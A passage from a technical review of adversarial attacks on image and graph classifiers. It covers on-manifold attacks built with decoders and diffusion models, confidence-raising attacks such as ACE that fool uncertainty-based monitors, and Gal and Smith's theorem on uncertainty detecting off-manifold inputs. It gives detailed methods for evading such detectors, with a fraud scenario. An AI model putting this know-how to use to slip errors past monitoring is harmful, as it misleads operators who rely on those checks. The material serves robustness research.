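Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on the original label. The attack uses projected gradient descent, but computes the gradient through both the classifier and the decoder. Stutz and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.3. With learned decoders, they also kept each of the code's ten values between −2 and 2, where most training codes lie.

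To preserve the label, they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so the decoder for fives learned to draw only fives. When they used one decoder for all classes, some attacks changed the true label even with $\eta$ reduced to 0.1. The separate decoders also made errors. One produced a misshapen A, and most of the adversarial faces were not very realistic.

A small change to the code can also produce a large change in the image. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same objective in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* and warn that the result may be far from the original in pixels. How much the image can change within the limit $\eta$ therefore depends on the decoder.

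The shape of the latent space causes a further error. A decoder is a continuous function, and its codes usually come from one connected region, so its images also form one connected set. If the real data come in separate pieces, as Brown found, the decoder must also produce images that belong to none of them. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) calls this a "topological mismatch". *MAD-VAE* (2020) describes a theorem that if the codes come from fewer Gaussian clusters than the data manifold has components, the learned manifold contains points outside the true one. Using a separate decoder for each class helps, but a single class can also have several pieces, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

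### Flat approximations

Xiao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no generator. They computed the covariance matrix of all training images with label $y$, which describes how their pixel values vary together. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which those images vary most. With these eigenvectors as the rows of a matrix $A_y$, the attack is

$$\max_{\|\Delta z\|_2\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f(x+A_y^{\top}\Delta z),\,y\big)$$

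The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the image changes by exactly the size of $\Delta z$. Unlike the decoder attack, this one has a strict limit on how much the image can change in pixel space.

This method is weak because it restricts inputs to a flat subspace, while the data manifold is curved. For example, points on a circle have one degree of freedom, but they vary equally in both directions of the plane, so the eigenvectors span the whole plane and the constraint excludes no point in it. For images, the method allows mixtures such as a double exposure of a letter at two angles. Xiao and colleagues also used very large subspaces. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values, the subspaces had between 500 and 3,000 dimensions, so the largest left out only 72.

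Nearest neighbours give a more local approximation. Stutz and colleagues used the 50 training images closest to an adversarial example to define a flat space centred on the original image. They then used least squares to find the point in that space closest to the adversarial example, and treated the distance between the two as the example's distance from the manifold. They call the approximation crude. If the neighbours are far apart, the flat space cuts across the curve of the manifold, so some real images appear to be off the manifold and some unrealistic mixtures of images appear to be on it. The measurement also requires the original image, which a monitor doesn't have.

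### Diffusion models

Recent attacks often use diffusion models, which produce much more realistic images than older generators. At each denoising step, the attacker can use the classifier's gradient to push the image in a direction that changes the classifier's output. Denoising pulls the image towards the learned manifold, but the gradient push may move it away.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, measured how often guided diffusion samples stay on a known manifold. The data lay around two crossing lines in a 512-dimensional space. They trained three diffusion models that differed only in what the network predicts, and used a classifier to steer each towards a chosen class. A sample counted as on the manifold if it was within the distance that covers 95% of the real data. The share of samples on the manifold was 93.3%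 for the model that predicts the clean data, 21.5% for the one that predicts the difference between data and noise, and 0.5% for the one that predicts the noise.

When a model predicts the noise, the classifier's gradient is least reliable at the start of generation, when the pull towards the manifold is also weakest. The noisy input is $z_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $t$ rises from 0 to 1 during generation. The classifier needs an estimate of the clean image $x$, and solving for $x$ requires dividing by $t$, which multiplies the error in the predicted noise by $(1-t)/t$. At $t=0.01$, that is a factor of 99.

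Lee and Lee also warn that classifier accuracy, the usual measure, can't reveal the problem because any image the classifier accepts counts as a success. They found that only two of 17 recent papers on this kind of steering checked whether the images stayed near the manifold.

Diffusion models can leave the manifold even without an attacker. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) shows that these models fill in the space between nearby clusters of data, and so generate samples the real distribution would never produce. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) proposes an attack that repeatedly pulls the image back towards the manifold while staying within a pixel limit. This attack also relies on an approximation, and a stronger generative model makes it closer but takes more compute.

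### Whether people accept the images as real

The experiments in *SCOOTER* tested six attacks on ImageNet photographs, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The 346 participants each rated 50 real images and 50 images altered by one of the attacks. To pass as unmodified, an attack's average rating had to be within 0.2 points of the average for real images, with statistical confidence. All six attacks failed:

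| Attack | Method | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even AdvPP, the most convincing attack, had a gap more than five times the margin, and it rarely fooled the classifier. ACA is the most relevant to the manifold constraint because it explicitly searches along a low-dimensional manifold inside a diffusion model. Fazlija and colleagues report that it tended to produce new images that only vaguely resembled the originals, with the main object drawn abstractly.

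The test was demanding because participants knew they were looking for modifications and the target network had adversarial training, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes. A person glancing at a camera feed would probably notice less. A visible alteration also doesn't prove that an image is off the manifold, since people doubted many real photographs too.

Automated checks did worse than people, though. One standard nearest-neighbour test measures the share of altered images that fall close to real ones in another neural network's feature space. Natural Color Fool scored 0.999, the highest of the six attacks, although people found its images the least convincing. An attack can therefore pass this test with images that most people would reject.

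Most published results on "on-manifold" attacks rely on a learned approximation of the manifold, which can be wrong in two ways. The generator may produce images that no camera would take, in which case some of the errors the attacker finds are really off-manifold errors. It may also leave out rare but real images, so a failed search doesn't show that the classifier is safe on the true manifold. Researchers can be certain that an attack stayed on the manifold only when they use synthetic data such as FONTS.

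## Attacks that raise a model's confidence

An attacker who wants an uncertainty monitor to accept a wrong answer can start from three kinds of input. If the model classifies the input correctly, the attacker has to change the label and make the model confident in the new one. If the model is already wrong but unsure, as with the binoculars that EfficientNet labelled as a tank, the attacker only has to raise its confidence. If the input belongs to none of the model's classes, every label is wrong, and the attacker only has to make the input look in-distribution. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked a network trained on handwritten digits this way, lowering the entropy of its predictions for images of letters.

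Raising confidence in existing errors does limited damage on a random stream of inputs. In the earlier ResNet-18 example, the monitor cut the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to about 0.5%. An attacker who makes the classifier confident about every input brings the rate back to 5%, but no higher. An attacker who can cause new errors or choose the inputs can push the rate above 5%.

### Why raising confidence takes a smaller change

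A two-class linear model shows the difference. Its score $s=w\cdot x+b$ acts as the gap between the logits, and the most effective attack moves every pixel in the direction that widens this gap. Suppose an image scores 0.4 in favour of the wrong class, which gives that class a confidence of 0.60. If the absolute weights add up to 300, changing each pixel by 0.01 raises the score from 0.4 to 3.4 and confidence in the wrong class to 0.97.

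Now add a monitor that accepts answers with confidence above 0.95, which corresponds to a score of 2.94. The change needed to get a wrong answer past it depends on the starting point:

| Model's answer before the attack | Change in score needed | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confidence 0.60 | 2.54 | 0.0085 |
| Right, confidence 0.60 | 3.34 | 0.0111 |
| Right, confidence 0.97 | 6.34 | 0.0211 |

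The confidently correct image needs a change two and a half times as large as the one needed for the image that the model already gets wrong. For the correct image with confidence 0.60, a small change of just over 0.0013 per pixel is enough to flip the label, but the model is then only about 50% confident in the new label, so the monitor rejects the image.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in deep networks. When an attack had to change the predicted label, uncertainty rose until the label flipped, and fell only as the attack pushed further into the new class. A conventional attack saves the altered image as soon as the network misclassifies it, when uncertainty is still high, so an uncertainty-based monitor is more likely to catch it.

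An attacker who only wants to disturb the ranking needs even less. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that, unlike an attack on a label, which either succeeds or fails, an attack on the ranking does some damage as soon as one wrong answer moves above one correct answer.

Raising confidence is harder than lowering it. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested a black-box attack on images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, that a ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence. The attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. For a vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The softmax function explains part of the difference. With two classes, the gap between the logits has to grow by 2.4 to raise confidence from 0.90 to 0.99, but only has to shrink by 0.8 to lower it to 0.80.

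### ACE reverses the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv call their attack ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. A good monitor ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and ACE aims for the opposite order without changing any label. It takes a single step for each image, using the gradient of the confidence score $\kappa$:

$$x'=\begin{cases}x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\kappa(x)) & \text{if the model is right}\\[2pt] x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\kappa(x)) & \text{if the model is wrong}\end{cases}$$

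If the step changes the predicted label, the program halves $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If that fails, it leaves the image as it was.

They measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and multiplied it by 1,000. ResNet50's value of 69.9 without an attack therefore means an average selective risk of about 7%. The table gives results on ImageNet, and its last column is each model's overall error rate times 1,000, which is the expected result for a monitor that ranks answers at random.

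| Model | No attack | Black-box, $\epsilon=0.05$ | White-box, $\epsilon=0.005$ | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 456.6 | 555.4 | 240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 300.9 | 553.3 | 223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 317.8 | 624.8 | 282 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 359.7 | 521.6 | 229 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 298.2 | 572.3 | 265 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 63.8 | 381 | 523.3 | 224 |

The attacks left accuracy unchanged, at 76.01% for ResNet50. But for every attacked model, ranking answers by confidence was worse than chance, so a user would have done better to ignore the confidence scores. The white-box attack brought ResNet50's area under the risk-coverage curve (multiplied by 1,000) close to 582, the approximate value if every error ranked above every correct answer. Under the same attack, almost all of EfficientNet's most confident 20% of answers were wrong.

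The black-box attack hurt ResNet50 most, probably because the stand-in networks that supplied the gradients were also ResNet50s. Similarly, the ensemble's area rose to 381 when the stand-ins were other ResNet50s, but only to 291 when they had different designs.

Ensembles gave some protection against very small changes. In the supplement to their paper, Galil and El-Yaniv report white-box attacks with $\epsilon=0.0005$, about an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The area rose to 269 for a single ResNet50, 155 for an ensemble of five and 134 for an ensemble of ten. Most of this advantage disappeared at ten times that limit, where the areas were 555, 523 and 511.

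A different uncertainty score didn't help much either. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked Monte Carlo dropout by targeting either the monitor's own score or the ordinary softmax confidence with dropout switched off. At $\epsilon=0.005$, the softmax attack did more harm. For a MobileNetV2 monitored by the variance between passes, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the area rose from about 120 to 453 when the attack targeted the variance and to 624 when it targeted softmax confidence. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of these scores the monitor uses.

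They also attacked SelectiveNet, which trains a separate output to decide which inputs to accept. A version built on VGG16 accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 test images and got 0.67% of those wrong. After a white-box attack, with coverage held at the same level, 8.29% of the accepted answers were wrong. Across the 10,000 test images, accepted errors rose from about 52 to about 645, which is nearly all of the 646 errors the network makes on the whole test set.

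These figures overstate what raising confidence can do by itself, because ACE also lowers confidence in correct answers. A deployed monitor usually keeps its threshold fixed, so the attack would make it suddenly reject many correct answers, and an operator might notice. The figures don't show this side effect because they hold coverage constant.

ACE also needs the true label of every image to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks, but suggest that an attacker could use the predictions of another accurate model instead. Some attackers don't need true labels. For example, the attacker trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

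### Raising confidence in every answer

Obadinma and colleagues tested raising and lowering confidence separately. Before any attack, their ResNet-50 was right 88.1% of the time on CIFAR-100, with an average confidence of 0.916 and an expected calibration error of 0.052. An attack that only raised confidence brought the average to 0.996 but increased the calibration error to only 0.124. An attack that only lowered confidence increased the error to 0.540. When the attack raised confidence in errors and lowered it in correct answers, as ACE does, the error reached 0.606.

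Most of the harm to calibration therefore came from lowered confidence in correct answers. Raising confidence did less harm because a model that is right 88% of the time has a calibration error of only about 0.12 even when it is fully confident in every answer. The vision transformer's calibration error even fell, from 0.064 to 0.043, because the network had been underconfident.

Calibration error, however, is a poor measure of the danger to a monitor. The ResNet's average confidence is 0.996, so at most 8% of its answers can have a confidence below 0.95. A monitor with that threshold would accept at least 92% of the answers. Even if every answer it rejected was wrong, it would still accept at least a third of the ResNet's errors.

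Obadinma and colleagues also tried to detect the altered images with three existing methods, and the results depended on the attacker's access. One detector, SpectralDefense, perfectly separated ordinary black-box attacks on CIFAR-100 from unaltered images, scoring 100 where guessing scores 50. It scored only 52 against the black-box attack that only raised confidence, but 94 against the white-box version, so attacks that leave the label unchanged aren't always hard to detect.

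Ledda and colleagues made raising confidence the whole aim. Their over-confidence attack looks for the perturbation that gives the lowest value of an uncertainty measure $U$, whether or not the model's answer is correct:

$$\min_{\delta}\;U(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p<\epsilon$$

This attack needs no true labels. Experiments on Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles compared two versions of it. The first directly minimises the variance between the models' outputs. The second, called the "stabilizing attack", pushes the average prediction towards the class that is already most likely. Both used 150 steps of projected gradient descent.

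On CIFAR-10, the stabilizing attack lowered both variance and entropy more than the attack on variance did, and neither attack reduced accuracy. As with ACE, the indirect target worked better, because models that are all confident in one class cannot disagree much. An attack on variance can succeed when the models agree on an uncertain answer, so it lowers entropy less.

With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the attacks reduced the variance of a five-network ensemble to about one in a million, and that of networks trained with dropout to about one in ten thousand. Ledda and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks. But Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles to dropout networks by the size of the remaining variance, while Galil and El-Yaniv looked at how well confidence still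 ranked the answers. A monitor depends on the ranking, and a tiny variance can still rank answers well if it is even smaller for the correct ones. Ledda and colleagues also tested the ranking on a mixture of ordinary images and altered out-of-distribution images, and strong attacks made ensembles reject the ordinary images first.

They also attacked deterministic uncertainty quantification, a method that needs only one network. It learns a central point for each class in the network's internal feature space, predicts the class with the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. An attacker can raise confidence by moving an input's features towards the nearest centre. Moving them towards another centre instead can change the label and lower the uncertainty at the same time. Ten steps were enough, compared with 150 for the other methods.

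In image segmentation, a network labels every pixel, and uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects. Minimising the variance lowered uncertainty overall but had less effect at the edges, because the network has to switch labels there. Ledda and colleagues therefore pushed the prediction for every pixel towards the most common label, usually "background". This lowered uncertainty across the whole image while changing each pixel by at most 2/255. In a system that looks for tumours or pedestrians, this attack would push the output towards an empty scene with low uncertainty.

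### Confident errors with low uncertainty

Attacks that start from a correct answer are harder, and researchers once hoped to detect them by measuring the model's uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues describe an early defence for CIFAR-10 that used the variance from Monte Carlo dropout to catch 96% of adversarial examples while wrongly rejecting 1% of ordinary images. A later attack that also targeted the variance evaded this defence 98% of the time, although it needed much larger perturbations.

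Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested whether the uncertainty estimates of Gaussian process classifiers can be used to detect adversarial examples. These Bayesian models base each prediction on how similar the input is to the training examples, and they also report a variance, which in the version tested is lowest near the training data. Adversarial examples should therefore have higher variance than ordinary inputs if they lie further from the data. The researchers rejected every input whose variance or average output fell outside the middle 95% of values for ordinary data. This worked well against most attacks on a spam filter, had mixed results on classifiers that tell a handwritten 1 from a 9, and did poorly on those that tell a 3 from an 8 or detect malware.

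None of those attacks tried to control the uncertainty. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made it part of the search. For a correctly classified input $x$, they looked for the smallest change that produces what they call a high-confidence-low-uncertainty example:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\delta}\;&\|\delta\|_2\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&\text{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95\\ &\text{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le\text{uncertainty}(x)\end{aligned}$$

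These attacks make the model confident in the wrong class. A monitor that checks either quantity would not flag the altered input, because the model is at least as certain about it as about the original.

The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly for this kind of search, so they ran it on a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty is smoother. They used five two-class tasks: spam, two pairs of handwritten digits and two pairs of clothing items. They report a success rate of 100%, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948.

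The limit on uncertainty forced the attacker to make only slightly larger changes, if any, in the three tasks with results reported both with and without it. Adding the limit raised the average change per feature from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3 against 8 and from 0.006 to 0.008 for spam, and left it at 0.053 for 1 against 9. The task of separating trousers from ankle boots required a much larger change, 0.194, so not every task was easy to attack.

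Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to a Bayesian neural network that they hadn't used in the search. Its accuracy fell considerably, and it was confident in many of its errors, often with low uncertainty. It was also unsure about some of the altered inputs that it classified correctly. For comparison, they used a strong standard attack to build examples against an ordinary neural network. These fooled the Bayesian network less often, and its errors on them mostly had lower confidence and higher uncertainty than its correct answers. A monitor could have caught many of the standard examples, but would have accepted many of the errors from the new attack. The tasks were small, and the Gaussian process used only 750 training examples, so the result doesn't show how often such examples would transfer between large models.

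Later work supports the conclusion that Bayesian methods don't reliably expose attacks. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) re-examined claims that Bayesian neural networks can detect adversarial examples. Its attack alternates between steps that change the prediction and steps that lower the uncertainty. Arce and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that Bayesian networks aren't guaranteed to resist attacks. With other models, an attacker may not need to target the uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* found that two other standard attacks lowered CLIP's entropy on most datasets, as PGD did.

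Arce and colleagues extended the approach to models that predict a number. In their example, a winery reports slightly altered measurements to a rating agency, whose Bayesian neural network estimates the wine's quality. The attack raised the predicted probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. It also increased the prediction's variance, which the researchers had set as a second goal. An agency that looks only at the probability would be confidently wrong, but one that also monitors the variance might notice the attack. In related tests, an attacker who didn't know the design of the agency's network could shift its estimate of the wine's value almost as well as one who did.

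### Graph networks and the limits on attackers

A graph neural network can classify an item partly from its connections to others, such as a bank account from the accounts it trades with. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, attack such networks by adding or removing only the target's own connections. A fraudster could do the same by trading with trusted accounts until the network is confident that the fraudster's account is legitimate. Changing a single connection can flip the label, so the attack avoids changes predicted to flip it and explores several altered graphs at once.

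The attack on confidence had modest effects on calibration. Across four datasets and five calibration methods, calibration error rose in 13 of the 20 combinations and fell in six. With temperature scaling on Cora, a citation graph of scientific papers, it rose from 0.045 to 0.070. As with the vision transformer, a fall can mean that the model was underconfident before the attack. Dang and colleagues also derive a formula in which an ideal over-confidence attack does more harm to more accurate models, but it can't be right for the usual measure of calibration. For a model that is always correct and fully confident, the formula gives an error of $(K-1)/K$ with $K$ classes, when the calibration error is actually zero.

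None of the searches described here requires the altered input to stay on the data manifold. Galil and El-Yaniv, Ledda and colleagues, and Obadinma and colleagues limit the size of the perturbation, Grosse and colleagues minimise it, and Dang and colleagues restrict which connections can change. In the linear example, the best perturbation follows the signs of the weights, which need not look like the difference between any two real images. These experiments therefore don't show whether a monitor would fail if the attacker could use only realistic inputs. But an attacker who raises confidence in an existing error can start from a real photograph that the model already gets wrong. A manifold constraint would leave that error in place and limit only how confident the attacker could make the model.

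## The argument that uncertainty exposes inputs off the manifold

In 2017 and 2018, several researchers proposed detecting adversarial inputs by the uncertainty they cause, without needing to know which attack produced them. Smith and Gal describe the hypothesis behind this idea: adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, in regions where the training data do not constrain the model's answer. The full argument has three steps:

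1. Adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold.
2. A model with good uncertainty estimates is uncertain off the manifold.
3. A threshold on uncertainty therefore catches adversarial inputs.

If an attacker can use only inputs on the manifold, the argument depends entirely on its first step. If that step holds without exception, the attacker has no adversarial inputs to choose from, with or without a monitor. If it fails, the second step does not help, because it does not cover errors on the manifold.

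### Early detection with dropout networks

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed the first step of the argument, that adversarial images lie off the manifold. They reasoned that moving an image along the manifold can change its true label, so a perturbation that preserves the label must push the image off the manifold. This doesn't follow, because an image can also move along the manifold without changing its label, as when a letter is rotated by 20 degrees.

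Their detector combined two scores. One compares the network's internal features for an image with those of training images that have the predicted label, and is low if its features are far from all of theirs. The other is the variance of the network's predictions across 50 dropout passes, which they added to catch altered images that end up close to the wrong class's data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the detector ranked an adversarial image as more suspicious than an ordinary or randomly noisy one with probability 0.926. This probability is called the AUC, and guessing gives 0.5.

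Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, found a similar pattern in entropy. As they strengthened a one-step attack on MNIST digits, an ordinary network became confidently wrong, while dropout networks also gave wrong labels but became less certain. They also used up to 40 small steps to push other digits towards the label 0. The dropout networks stayed fairly unsure, and when one became confident, the image had come to look like a 0. Li and Gal note that some other attacks, which minimise the perturbation, keep images near the manifold.

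Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested a one-step attack on four kinds of Bayesian neural network. Accuracy dropped quickly, but entropy and mutual information rose, much as they did under random noise. Rawat and colleagues suggest that the networks may treat adversarial images as points far from the training data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested both of Feinman and colleagues' scores with a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector. The dropout variance still caught 75% of the altered MNIST images and 95% of those from CIFAR-10. It also caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed to evade it, and only a redesigned attack reached the 98% success rate mentioned earlier. The other score failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attack was not designed to evade it. 80% of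 the adversarial images scored higher than the originals, so by this measure they were closer to the training data.

The paper also gives a reason why adversarial images stand out on MNIST. Pixels near the border are almost always zero in real digits, and a typical attack makes them slightly positive. A detector based on principal components detected this difference on MNIST, but the same analysis found no difference on CIFAR-10. Much of the early evidence therefore came from a dataset where attacks nearly always leave the manifold unless they are designed to stay on it.

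Smith and Gal refined the second step by asking which uncertainty score to use. They blended pairs of digits by averaging either their pixels, which gives a double exposure that nobody would write, or their latent codes, which gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures, so it seemed the better sign that an image was off the manifold. They then attacked a dropout network that classifies images as cats or dogs. Under an iterative attack that changed 90% of the labels, mutual information detected adversarial images with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.07 for entropy. An AUC so far below 0.5 means the network's predictions usually had lower entropy on the adversarial images than on the others. A later re-test, described below, found that errors in the code had distorted these results.

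### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith turned the argument into a theorem. Their model chooses between two classes, and its output $p(x)$, the probability of class 1, varies continuously with the input $x$. For a small number $\gamma$, such as 0.1, the model counts as confident in class 1 if $p(x)>1-\gamma$ and in class 0 if $p(x)<\gamma$. They assume that no training input appears with both labels.

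The first condition is that the model shares all the invariances of the data. A transformation $T$ is an invariance if it leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so that $p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid T(x))$ for the training inputs. Applying all such transformations to all the training inputs gives an augmented training set, which may be infinite. The model must output exactly 1 for every point in this set labeled 1 and exactly 0 for every point labeled 0. Since nobody trains on the augmented set, the invariance has to come from the model's design, as when a convolutional network treats shifted copies of an image alike.

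The model stays confident within a ball of radius $\delta_x$ around each augmented training point $x$. The second condition requires epistemic uncertainty, measured by the mutual information $I(x)$, to exceed $H(\gamma)$ everywhere outside these balls. Here $H(\gamma)$ is the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, which is 0.33 nats for $\gamma=0.1$.

The proof begins by showing that the balls exist. The output is exactly 0 or 1 at each augmented training point and varies continuously, so it must stay within $\gamma$ of that value for some distance around the point. Every possible input is then either inside a ball or outside all of them. Inside a ball, the model confidently gives the label of the training point at the centre, so a perturbation that stays in the ball can't change the label. Outside the balls, the proof uses the fact that mutual information never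 exceeds predictive entropy:

$$H(p(x))\ge I(x)>H(\gamma)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\gamma<p(x)<1-\gamma$$

The model is therefore not confident in either class, so it has no adversarial examples, even under Gal and Smith's broad definition, which includes meaningless images labelled with high confidence.

The theorem covers the manifold as well as the space around it if every real input is a transformed version of some training input. The augmented training set then contains all real inputs, and the model labels them correctly with complete confidence. An input off the manifold either is close enough to a real input to get the same label or makes the model uncertain.

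Gal and Smith point out that a model can trivially avoid adversarial examples by rejecting everything except its exact training inputs. Of the two conditions, uncertainty outside the balls prevents confident errors, and invariance extends the balls to inputs the model hasn't seen, which gives the monitor useful coverage.

### The reply to the spheres experiment

An experiment with data on two concentric spheres seemed to contradict any such theorem, because a network trained on points from both spheres made errors at other points on them. Gal and Smith reply that the network was not built to be rotation-invariant. A rotation-invariant model must give the same output at every point on a sphere, so one labelled training point from each sphere is enough to determine its output everywhere on both.

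They then compare idealised models on this problem. An ordinary network with rotation invariance makes no errors on the spheres, but it could still be confidently wrong at a distance from the centre that was absent from its training data. A Bayesian network without the invariance makes no confident errors anywhere, but it is uncertain at nearly every point on the spheres. Only a Bayesian network with the invariance avoids confident errors everywhere and still classifies points on the spheres with confidence.

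This reply shows that errors on the manifold aren't inevitable, but the argument depends on knowing the right invariance in advance. For the spheres, rotation invariance reduces the task to measuring the distance from the centre. Gal and Smith concede that for real data it is very difficult to say which transformations leave the label unchanged.

### What the two conditions require

The first condition is much stronger than it sounds, because it covers every transformation that preserves the labels. One such transformation turns each training photograph of a cat into a different cat photograph that the model has never seen. A model that is invariant to all such transformations labels every cat correctly. The condition therefore assumes near-perfect generalisation, but the dispute is about whether classifiers make errors on the manifold.

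Gal and Smith defend the condition by arguing that a model with zero expected error on unambiguous data must share all the invariances of the data, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. They take accuracy above 99% on MNIST test images as evidence that real networks come close. But high average accuracy doesn't rule out rare errors that an attacker could search for.

The second condition has a technical flaw that makes it impossible to satisfy exactly as written. With $\gamma=0.1$ again, the model is more than 90% confident everywhere inside the balls, so by continuity it is at least 90% confident on the outer edge of the region they cover. Entropy there is at most 0.33 nats. But the edge counts as outside the balls, so the condition requires mutual information there to be above 0.33 nats, which is impossible because mutual information can't exceed entropy.

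The theorem can be repaired with a looser definition of the balls, in which they extend as far as the model gives their centre's label a probability above 0.7. Entropy at the edge can then be 0.61 nats, which is high enough for mutual information to exceed 0.33, and the rest of the proof still works. But more than half of the entropy at the edge must still come from disagreement between plausible models, so uncertainty must rise quickly just where confidence begins to fall.

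Gal and Smith say they haven't proved that a model satisfying their conditions exists. They note that the second condition fails for some Bayesian models, whose uncertainty rises too slowly away from the data or doesn't rise at all.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that answers inside a ball are correct, only that they match the label at the centre. The size of the ball depends on the model, and a model that stays confident over too large a distance would still classify a digit as a 3 after small changes had turned it into a 5, as happened in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues.

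### Experiments on Manifold MNIST

To test the idea, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability density they could calculate. They trained an encoder and decoder on MNIST with a latent code of two numbers, then kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They placed a small Gaussian on each code and combined them to get a known density over the latent space. They then drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them into images. This dataset, Manifold MNIST, includes some ambiguous digits, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that labels are unambiguous.

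They first attacked an ordinary network with gradient steps. As the images became adversarial, their density fell on average, even while they still resembled the original digits. This supports the first step of the argument for that attack, which was not constrained to stay on the manifold.

They next trained a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method available, and measured its mutual information on images decoded from a regular grid of codes. Mutual information had a strong negative correlation with density. But all of these images lay on the decoder's two-dimensional surface, so the experiment shows that the network was uncertain about rare or malformed decoder outputs. It doesn't directly measure the network's uncertainty about images away from that surface.

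Finally, they tried to change the predicted labels of test images with the momentum iterative method, a multi-step gradient attack that won a 2017 competition. For comparison, they added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the share of labels changed and the average entropy of the predictions, which is at most 1.10 nats with three classes.

| Network | Maximum change | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
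|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger limit, the attack changed nearly every label that the ordinary network gave, and the network's confidence in its wrong answers was almost complete. The Bayesian network was much more robust, and its confidence fell. An entropy threshold that works on the Bayesian network would be useless on the ordinary one, whose predictions had lower entropy under attack than under noise.

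However, noise raised the Bayesian network's entropy almost as much as the attack did, even though 77% of the noisy images kept their correct label. A monitor strict enough to reject most of the attacked images would probably also reject many of these correct answers. Noise also changed far more of the Bayesian network's labels than of the ordinary network's, which partly explains why the attack looks little better than noise.

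The attack was designed only to change the label, not to keep uncertainty low. It also drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient calculation. An attacker could instead compute the gradient of the averaged prediction, which is what the monitor uses. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the network would resist an attacker trying to get past an uncertainty monitor.

### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

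Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large networks, so Gal and Smith also compared it with Monte Carlo dropout on ordinary MNIST digits. They again decoded a grid of two-number codes and mapped the mutual information. The two methods mostly agreed near the training data. Further away, the dropout network had regions of zero mutual information where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed substantial uncertainty. In a separate paper, Smith and Gal also found such gaps, including one where the network confidently labelled a meaningless shape as a 2. They attribute the gaps to dropout's tendency to stay close to one good set of weights.

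An attacker can find these gaps without gradients. Gal and Smith's method queries the network at each code on the grid, keeps the codes with low mutual information, and decodes the ones furthest from any training code. In a small test with 15 images, 76% of the results were meaningless images that the network labelled with a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. These images are off the true manifold, because nobody would write them, but they all lie on the decoder's surface, so an attack restricted to a learned manifold could use them.

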